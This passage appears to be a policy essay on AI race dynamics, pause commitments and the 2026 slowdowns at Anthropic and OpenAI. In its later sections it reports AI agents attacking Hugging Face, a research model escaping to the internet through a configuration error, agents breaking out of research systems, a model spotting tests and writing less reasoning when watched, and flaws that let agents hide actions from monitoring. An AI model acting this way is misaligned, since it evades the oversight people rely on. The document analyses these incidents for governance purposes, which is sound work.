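More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then does more to improve a state's chance of winning. The effect of information also depends on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues simulate a race between fairly hostile states whose capabilities vary moderately. Compared with each state knowing only its own capability, knowing each other's makes the race safer when m, the measure of decisiveness, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is above that.

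As in Armstrong and colleagues' race, the danger comes from nearly level states if capabilities are public and from weak states if capabilities are secret. Unlike in that race, a weak state can also beat a stronger one by luck.

As luck matters more, cutting corners helps less, and states that know they are evenly matched soon become more careful. A weak state that doesn't know its rival's strength adjusts more slowly, so secrecy is worse below the crossover. The difference can be small. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, with the same settings, the paper's formulas give a risk of about 49% with or without secrecy.

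A race can also become more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important fission results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb would require, and the American effort grew rapidly. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public knowledge of capabilities helps when research is uncertain, but that secrecy is safer near the end of a race.

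If AI follows this pattern, information would become more dangerous to share during a takeoff, just when a leader most wants to know how close its rivals are. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Progress that depends mainly on compute would suggest a highly decisive race (a high m), while progress that depends on unexpected discoveries would suggest a less decisive one.

The model also leaves out the main benefit of information in Fudenberg and Koh's race, which is that each side can stop because it sees the other stop.

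Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four historical cases:

| Information about capabilities | Laggard close behind | Laggard far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Private | South Africa's nuclear programme, low risk | Race for intercontinental missiles, high risk |
| Public | Space race, high risk | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, low risk |

These cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, so their fit is weak evidence for it. The missile race also fits awkwardly in the right-hand column, because the United States believed it was far behind when it was ahead.

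### Two rivals that were weaker than they seemed

The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb. In June 1942 Compton, who later set the limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before American ones would be ready. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains that he had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew. They did know it, but they thought a bomb would take an immense effort, and at about that time Germany decided not to give the work priority.

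The Allies learned this gradually:

- At the end of 1943, British intelligence concluded that the German programme was going nowhere.
- In January 1944, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied that he could not accept this as final while there were reports he could not explain away.
- In June 1944, Secretary of War Henry Stimson described the race with Germany to members of Congress in the past tense.
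- In late November 1944, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.
- In the spring of 1945, the Allies seized the remaining German materials and scientists, which appears to have convinced Groves.

Work on the bomb continued, and the first test took place in July 1945. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only one to leave for moral reasons, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*. In a passage quoted in Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he says he had long doubted that his work was justified but stayed in case the Germans found a shortcut to a bomb. He resigned when he learned that they had abandoned their project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

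In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat gives several reasons why his colleagues stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and some feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The project's leaders had other aims too. According to Rotblat, Groves said over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Arjun Makhijani, who writes on nuclear policy, notes that officials discussed a specific Japanese target, the fleet at Truk, but only vaguely considered using the bomb against Germany.

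Groves wanted every sign of a German bomb explained away before he would discount the threat. A leader that applied this standard to AI would almost never pause, because it can't prove that no rival is close. The break-even rule is much less strict. In the example, pausing is justified if the chance that a rival will overtake is below one third, and the British assessment of 1943 might have met a similar test.

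The Manhattan Project shows that a project can outlast the rival that justified it. The comparison is limited, because the project was a wartime weapons programme and stopping it would not have been a pause for safety work. Better information about a rival changes the decision only if the rival is the real reason for hurrying. A developer that says a rival prevents it from slowing down could state in advance what evidence would change its mind.

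The United States made a different mistake about Soviet missiles. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in the following weeks launched the first artificial satellites. An official American estimate later that year said the missile tests had "an extremely high priority". A CIA history (1975) dates the start of the "missile gap" controversy to this estimate.

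The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The official estimate in early 1960 was lower, at 35 on launchers by mid-1960 and 140 to 200 by mid-1961. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

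British analysts estimated the Soviet intercontinental missile programme more accurately than the Americans did from much the same raw intelligence, so a lack of facts was only part of the problem. The CIA's internal *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) says the American estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. It attributes the crisis to the impression made on analysts, politicians and the public by the Soviet surge in missile development and space flight. A surprisingly good AI model from a lagging rival could have a similar effect.

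The first successful mission of the American spy satellite Corona, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty. But according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, definitive proof that there were no missiles in unexplored parts of Siberia came only in late 1961. By then, the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61*, dated 21 September 1961 and later published by the State Department, had made a "sharp downward revision".

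The American force still grew to over 1,000 missiles by 1965. The United States had other reasons to build them, including deterrence, but correcting the estimate did not end the build-up that the mistake had encouraged.

In both cases the Americans overestimated their rival. Leaders can also underestimate a rival, as American officials did with Soviet progress before the first satellite launch. Two cases are too few to tell which error is more common, but they show that each can last for years.

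### Reducing the uncertainty

Intelligence eventually showed whether the missile gap was real. Bird (2013), in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with the breakthrough. Missile launchers were large physical objects, so photographs could settle the question. For AI, similar methods could show how much computing power a rival has. That would help narrow the estimate of how far apart the two sides might be, but spies or insiders would have to report on the quality of the rival's algorithms and unreleased models.

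Amodei wants independent evaluators embedded in AI companies, with ongoing access similar to that of employees, as banking supervisors sometimes have at banks. He calls this the key step for making promises to slow down verifiable. The evaluators could directly confirm that a company had paused, or compare the unreleased models of several companies.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows why access to unreleased models matters. It models two companies that can change their speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the more advanced company moves ahead of safety knowledge, both face a risk of disaster. The companies can pace themselves by advancing exactly as fast as safety knowledge does, but each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when the other deploys its model.

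A company that breaks the arrangement can therefore build a secret lead before its rival reacts. If the arrangement holds companies to half their full speed and the rival takes six months to react, the cheater gains three months' worth of full-speed progress. The rival then starts racing too, but the cheater keeps its lead.

The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on how dangerous it is to move ahead of safety. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to one set of assumptions: safety advances at half speed, a month of full-speed progress raises a company's profits by 3% and lowers its rival's by 2%, and future profits lose 2% of their value for each month of waiting.

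| Monthly risk of disaster once a company is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6% | 7 months |
| 0.7% | 14 months |
| 1% | 40 months |
| 1.5% or more | Any lag |

Evaluators who reported on unreleased models would shorten the lag. At a monthly risk of 0.6%, this could make pacing possible for companies that keep their models in-house for a year. At a lower risk, the companies would rather race even if they knew exactly where their rivals stood. Evaluators can also report only on companies that let them in. Amodei recognises that verifying restraint by authoritarian governments would be difficult, and a leader whose closest rival was Chinese might still have to rely on intelligence.

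### Reassuring a rival without encouraging it

Disclosure can also reassure rivals. If a leader stops releasing models, outsiders can't tell whether it has paused or is working in secret, and a rival that suspects secret work has a reason to speed up. The leader could let evaluators report how much compute it uses for training and how capable its best unreleased model is. It wouldn't need to publish the methods behind that model, since doing so would help rivals catch up.

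A laggard can reassure the leader in the same way. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous arms race by credibly sharing its true capabilities. But it was exaggerating them to gain political concessions, so it did not want to reveal how few missiles it had. Chinese AI developers already reveal a good deal about their capabilities through their open-weight releases.

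Openness may let a laggard discover that it could win. Research on patent races, summarised in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016), describes companies that disclose progress to signal strength or make rivals drop out. This works best when the rival is far behind. If the rival is close, disclosure may lead it to try harder. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* suggests that the danger is greatest when the laggard is both capable and very hostile, because it may use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe.

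One way to limit the danger is to disclose less. In the example of the four-month pause, the leader only needs to know whether any rival is within four months. An evaluator with access to all the companies could answer yes or no without telling the rivals. But if the rivals knew that the leader would pause after a "no", they could infer that one of them was close if it carried on. The leader could avoid this by committing beforehand to a pause short enough to be safe in any case, such as just under two months in the example, though it would lose the benefit of a longer pause if its lead turned out to be large.

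A leader could also offer a close rival something in return for holding back. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a deal in which the leader shares other technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the reward for winning is high, the deal works only for some sizes of gap, so both sides would need a fairly good idea of how far apart they are before relying on it.

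## Promises to pause and what leading companies did in 2026

A leader that commits in advance to a pause gives its rivals less reason to hurry if they believe the commitment, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Since 2023, AI companies have published policies on when they would hold back. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work, which gives a first indication of how reliable such promises are.

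### Why a promise to pause is hard to believe

Companies usually make this promise before they have a lead, when they give up almost nothing by making it. Suppose a company promises to pause for three months if it ever gets far ahead, which has a 20% chance of happening. The company immediately gains 3 units of value from the promise, because it attracts careful researchers and reassures lawmakers. If the company does get far ahead, it would lose 10 units in sales and market position by keeping the promise, or 4 units in trust by breaking it.

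With a 20% chance of getting the lead, a company that intends to keep its promise expects to lose 20% × 10 = 2, while one that intends to break it expects to lose 20% × 4 = 0.8. Both gain by promising, so outsiders can't tell from the promise which company will keep it. If the lead arrives, the company loses 6 less by breaking the promise than by keeping it. It will pause only if it values the extra safety at more than 6, and nobody outside the company knows how much it values that safety.

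The loss from pausing may also grow before the promise falls due. Rodriguez (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast host, points out that a competitor whose AI systems did all of its research could make several months' progress during a one-month pause. If the loss from pausing rose from 10 to 30, the company would have to value the extra safety at more than 26.

The company's own managers also decide whether the conditions for a pause have been met, judging whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, whether the company is ahead and whether its safeguards are good enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's earlier safety policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

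The evidence is often unclear enough that this incentive could influence how companies interpret it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has also withdrawn a promise shortly before it fell due. Its 2023 policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped that promise in March 2025. In May it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that level 4 still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had promised. An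 Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated, and the company said its newer one did set capability thresholds for level 4.

Anthropic had promised only to write down definitions and tests. The promise placed no burden on the company for 18 months, and Anthropic dropped it two months before it was due. A promise to stop training would be far harder to keep.

### What the written policies require

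The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, came close to an unconditional promise to pause. It required the company to temporarily stop training more powerful models "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary ...", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The requirement applied whether or not Anthropic's rivals were careful.

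Anthropic could always revise the policy, however. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit to following the industry recommendations alone.

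An appendix sets out commitments that depend on competitors, quoted here from version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. The clause for a company in the lead applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. This obligation lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

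If Anthropic were six months ahead and its safeguards needed another four months, it would pause for four months under both its 2023 policy and its new one. If it were three months ahead and its safeguards needed five, the 2023 policy would leave it two months behind. Under the new policy, it could resume before the three months were over, with its safeguards unfinished.

The clause therefore commits Anthropic to spend part of a lead and keep the rest, much as Greenblatt and Larsen recommend in their Plan C. But the policy doesn't quantify "significant" or "soon", so Anthropic could end a pause with one month of its lead left or with five.

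A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, in a way that suggests further acceleration. For example, if effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold in a year at double speed.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving almost twice as fast, mostly because of AI assistance. This puts the company close to that threshold, though the estimate is uncertain. Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April and July. Since July, a model does not cross it if the overall pace of progress is constant or falling, even if progress would be much slower without AI. There is a case for this change, because a steady trend need not turn into a runaway one. But it illustrates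 Rodriguez's complaint that each company sets its own thresholds, evaluates its own models and can change the thresholds whenever it likes.

Anthropic would probably not have to pause even if one of its models crossed the line. If OpenAI is two months behind, Anthropic can hardly have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The clause covers every competitor, so a seven-month lead over China does not change this. It would apply only if one company pulled far ahead of all the others, which has rarely happened since GPT-4.

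A separate clause covers the opposite case, in which every competitor with a highly capable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed their safety efforts and delay its work until it does, but a single competitor that cannot show this releases it from the obligation. In June 2026 Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, made a similar objection to another Anthropic pledge, which applied only if all its rivals slowed down too. The newsletter called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would never slow down.

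Anthropic can pause even when no clause requires it, and says it would strongly consider doing so. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve its risk assessments. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models being dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, must also approve. The board must approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic must publish them by the day they take effect. Anthropic could therefore remove a clause the day before that clause would have required it to pause.

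OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and requires safeguards for models that cross them. Rodriguez reports that since 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. When it introduced the clause, OpenAI said it would announce any such change first and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a comparable provision, under which the company's adoption of some safeguards could depend on what other developers did.

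| Policy | When the company has to hold back | What a rival can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to February 2026 | Its safeguards fall behind its models | Nothing directly, though Anthropic could revise the policy |
| Anthropic since February 2026, if it is far ahead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model and nobody else soon will | A rival that catches up ends the obligation |
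| Anthropic since February 2026, if rivals are careful | It cannot match the safety of all competitors at that level | One careless rival ends the obligation |
| OpenAI since 2025 | A model crosses a threshold without the required safeguards | A careless release by a rival allows OpenAI to relax its requirements |

The rival clauses have a sensible purpose, since a careful company that drops out may achieve little. But under all of these policies, each company judges its rivals itself, and it can be wrong about them or have an interest in thinking the worst of them.

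OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the rewrite to Astra, a model that was approaching OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI said it aimed to extend its safeguards to training as well as release, though changing rules as a model reaches them invites suspicion. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its own staff, and another before release to customers (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

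### What the companies held back

The companies that slowed down in 2026 did so by choice or in reaction to something that had gone wrong. None of the slowdowns followed from Anthropic's clause for a company that is far ahead. The dates and reasons below come from the companies themselves.

| Company | What it held back | When | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Release of Mythos | February to June | About 4 months | Too dangerous for the public |
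| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced 18 August | 2 weeks | Better security and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | A few weeks | More evidence that its models and safeguards work as intended |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days | A research model had reached the internet |
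| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September | Open-ended | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January | At least 6 weeks | Better security and alignment |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | Announced 30 November | 14 days per model | A first step towards a speed limit |

The longest delay with a known end was for Mythos, a finished model. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months is a long delay when most leading models hold the top place for only about seven weeks.

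Anthropic's release delay is the clearest example among the 2026 slowdowns of a company giving up a commercial lead. Like other release delays, it may not have reduced the company's lead in capability. The precaution was also imperfect, as an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools connected to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume.

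OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could study the models' behaviour. Much of the work on Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move it to more secure systems, and it moved safety research first.

OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that the August pause was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". In another statement, it presented the pause as proof that it would keep its promise to slow or stop if going on posed an unacceptable risk. That is partly fair, since OpenAI did stop some valuable work, but it did so after the attack had happened. A promise to pause before any harm occurs is harder to keep, because nobody has yet seen the harm.

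Anthropic came to a different conclusion about its own models. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that, days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during testing, but they had not broken out of a closed environment, because staff had accidentally given them internet access. The two companies may have faced different risks, but outsiders had to judge this largely from the companies' own accounts.

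A pause can also help a company keep scarce researchers, which makes up for some of what it loses by pausing. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior staff had recently left.

The pause did not settle whether Astra was safe. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking and said it needed stronger safeguards for release. Rodriguez describes tests in which Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When testers told the model that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra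 was safe, and OpenAI released it. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had welcomed the pause because she thinks pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and by that measure better security was not enough.

The September pause also followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services that let them reach the live internet and contact other agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate from them. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions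 and resumed training on 1 October.

This pause helped other organisations protect themselves against one of the flaws, which OpenAI reported in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI also resumed training under stricter conditions, with no internet access for the models being trained. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research said they had not verified the fixes.

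OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself, and rivals who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have thought it was still paused. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race, companies stop together only if each can quickly see what the other is doing, so a delay of that length makes stopping together harder.

OpenAI also stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company wanted to balance the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. On 18 November, OpenAI still cited it as an example of a model it was holding back. This is closer to spending a lead than the two pauses were, because the company kept a newer model from paying customers. But it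 resumed training its frontier models three days after halting the release.

### Anthropic's six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 looks most like a leader deliberately spending its lead. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security before it trained its next generation of models, and that no incident had prompted the decision (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

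Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were two months ahead of OpenAI and stopped all progress for six weeks, it would lose more than two thirds of its lead. But the company delayed only pretraining. The AI Futures Project expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which is less than 5% of a two-month lead.

One of StanislavKrym's readers suspected that Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November fits this suspicion but proves little, because companies release models so often. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably speak out if Anthropic were using the delay as cover to race ahead. The risk of an employee speaking out does constrain the company, but only if employees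 know what the original plan was.

A third reader, Roger Dearnaley, pointed to losses beyond the six weeks, including a significant number of researchers moved from capability work to alignment and safety. He also argued that Anthropic had room to slow down because Chinese developers were finding it harder to copy American models and safety problems had held up OpenAI for about as long. OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning add up to 25 days, 17 fewer than Anthropic's six weeks. The companies paused different kinds of work, so the difference is only a rough estimate of the time Anthropic lost relative to its closest rival.

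The AI Futures Project expects the 14-day waiting period to cause a delay of two to four weeks, so the waiting period may matter more if it lasts. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experiment and a small step towards a limit on AI systems that improve themselves. It would set Anthropic back more as models did more of the research, which is also when Anthropic would be most tempted to end the experiment.

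Alignment, security and safety research are exempt, which makes sense if the purpose is to let safety work catch up. But some research advances both safety and capabilities. A better method for making a model follow instructions might make it safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides how to classify that research.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI gave the most specific figures. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the model activity it monitors. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" without putting a number on either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes outside experts who estimated that investigating the Hugging Face attack used $4 million to $15 million of compute, not counting the paused training or the engineers' time.

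The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) cites an essay in which OpenAI's leaders say that the September pause hurt the company competitively, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. The claim of competitive harm is plausible, but OpenAI used it to argue for shared standards and did not name a customer it lost or a model it delayed because of the pause.

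The best evidence that safety measures have slowed Anthropic's work is the document it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft, and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. The newsletter's writer believes the delay was real because a company that misleads investors in such a document risks legal action. The warning is weaker evidence, since companies list many risks that never materialise.

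Investors did not treat the announcement on 30 November as bad news. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to close at $106.45. Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%, but that figure is for the morning.

The rise does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares. Investors had also known for five weeks that the delay would last more than a month, so the price probably already reflected it. Even so, the shares would hardly have risen so far if investors had expected serious damage from the extra weeks.

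### What outsiders can check

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and Tech Trenches bases its main criticism on this. The company is the only source for both the plan and the delay, and it alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The newsletter makes the same point about the 14 days. Amodei suggests that an independent evaluator could judge which research counts as safety work, but he does not say that anyone will check the waiting period or publish a record of it.

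Anthropic also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company's shares began trading. OpenAI continued its customer-facing work during its August pause. This is a fair objection to the claim that the companies stopped, but a weaker objection to the delays themselves, because Amodei is worried about the risk from more capable future models, and a company could slow those down while selling the ones it already has.

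Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic's warnings in 2026 tended to coincide with product launches or share sales, though it admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. Because a new model comes out every few weeks, almost any warning would fall near a launch.

Evaluators embedded in the companies could check much of this, and both companies have committed to them. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) thinks the companies have not fully kept that commitment. They have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access of employees, partly to protect their intellectual property. Amodei has promised to stop if Anthropic can no longer build AI safely. Even a sincere promise like this can have no effect if nothing would ever count as a reason to act on it, and Zvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would recognise that Anthropic had reached that point.

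OpenAI made an even larger promise on the day of Anthropic's announcement. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build it than give up human control, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches objects that the promise has no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body.

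OpenAI did offer one thing outsiders could follow, a commitment to publish its progress over time on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If OpenAI claimed to be slowing down while this figure improved as fast as before, outsiders would have reason to doubt the claim. The figures would come from OpenAI itself, so they would be much more convincing if an evaluator with access to its unreleased models confirmed them.

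## Slowing down together

OpenAI's leaders said that the September pause hurt the company competitively, and any company that slows down alone runs this risk. If its rivals slow down by the same amount, it gains time for safety work and keeps its lead. Suppose again that Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If both American companies stop for four months, Anthropic stays two months ahead of OpenAI, but the American lead over China shrinks to three months, or a little more if Chinese developers have less to copy. If the Chinese developer also stops for four months, all the leads stay the same.

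### Why companies race when both would rather slow down

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Some illustrative numbers show what creates the dilemma. Suppose that each company that slows down reduces the shared danger by an amount worth 3 to both companies. If only one slows down, it also loses customers and staff worth 5 to its rival. The table gives the company's payoff first and its rival's second:

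| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 6, 6 | −2, 8 |
| Company races | 8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Each company gets 2 more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get nothing, although each would get 6 if both slowed down. If the companies thought the danger was great enough that each slowdown was worth more than 5 to both, each would slow down even if the other raced.

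Companies may also face this choice again with every new model. Suppose each slows down only as long as the other does. A company that races gets 8 once and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps slowing down gets 6 every round. If the chance of another round is 25%, slowing down gives an expected total of 6 ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 8, the same as racing, so slowing down is better when the chance is above 25%. If a company could race for four rounds before its rival noticed, getting 8 each time, the chance would have to be above 71%. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten that delay. Repetition helps least during a takeoff, when a company may expect its next model to decide the race.

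Verification also lets a company promise to slow down only if others do. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". If each company can quickly see what the other is doing, neither can race alone for long, and the realistic outcomes are 6 each or nothing.

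A law can change the payoffs directly. In the example, a penalty worth more than 2 makes slowing down the better choice. If regulators catch only half of the companies that break the law, the penalty has to be worth more than 4.

### Commitments by companies

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Such a promise gives a leader one less rival to worry about. But OpenAI alone judges whether a project qualifies, and the promise doesn't commit OpenAI to slowing down while it is ahead.

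*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research and notifies other developers, who pause related work. The developers then study the problem, add safeguards and resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer therefore gives up less by reporting a danger than it would by pausing alone. Alaga and Schuett considered enforcing the scheme through public pressure, contracts, a shared auditor or a law, and saw antitrust law as a major obstacle. The scheme also depends on reliable tests, which are harder to design for models that, like Astra, can often tell when they are being tested.

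The limits on superintelligence that OpenAI's leaders called for in November would also depend on an agreement between developers. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises the reasoning of Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could slip out of human control if people couldn't understand it. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with people's ability to monitor what its models were doing.

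Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal doesn't say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal would measure progress partly by perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make its models much more capable without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

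In September, the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures could make it easier to see whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but they don't limit how fast it develops AI.

### Laws for every American developer

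A law could cover developers that refuse to join an agreement. Amodei wants American legislation to include at least five elements, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

1. Companies assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it in-house.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations test models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
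3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies.
4. Companies observe a waiting period for much more capable models.
5. Companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Zvi supports both positions but doubts that risk assessments and testing would have any "teeth". He thinks a company determined to game a risk report could easily do so. He also says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and follows a separate policy in practice.

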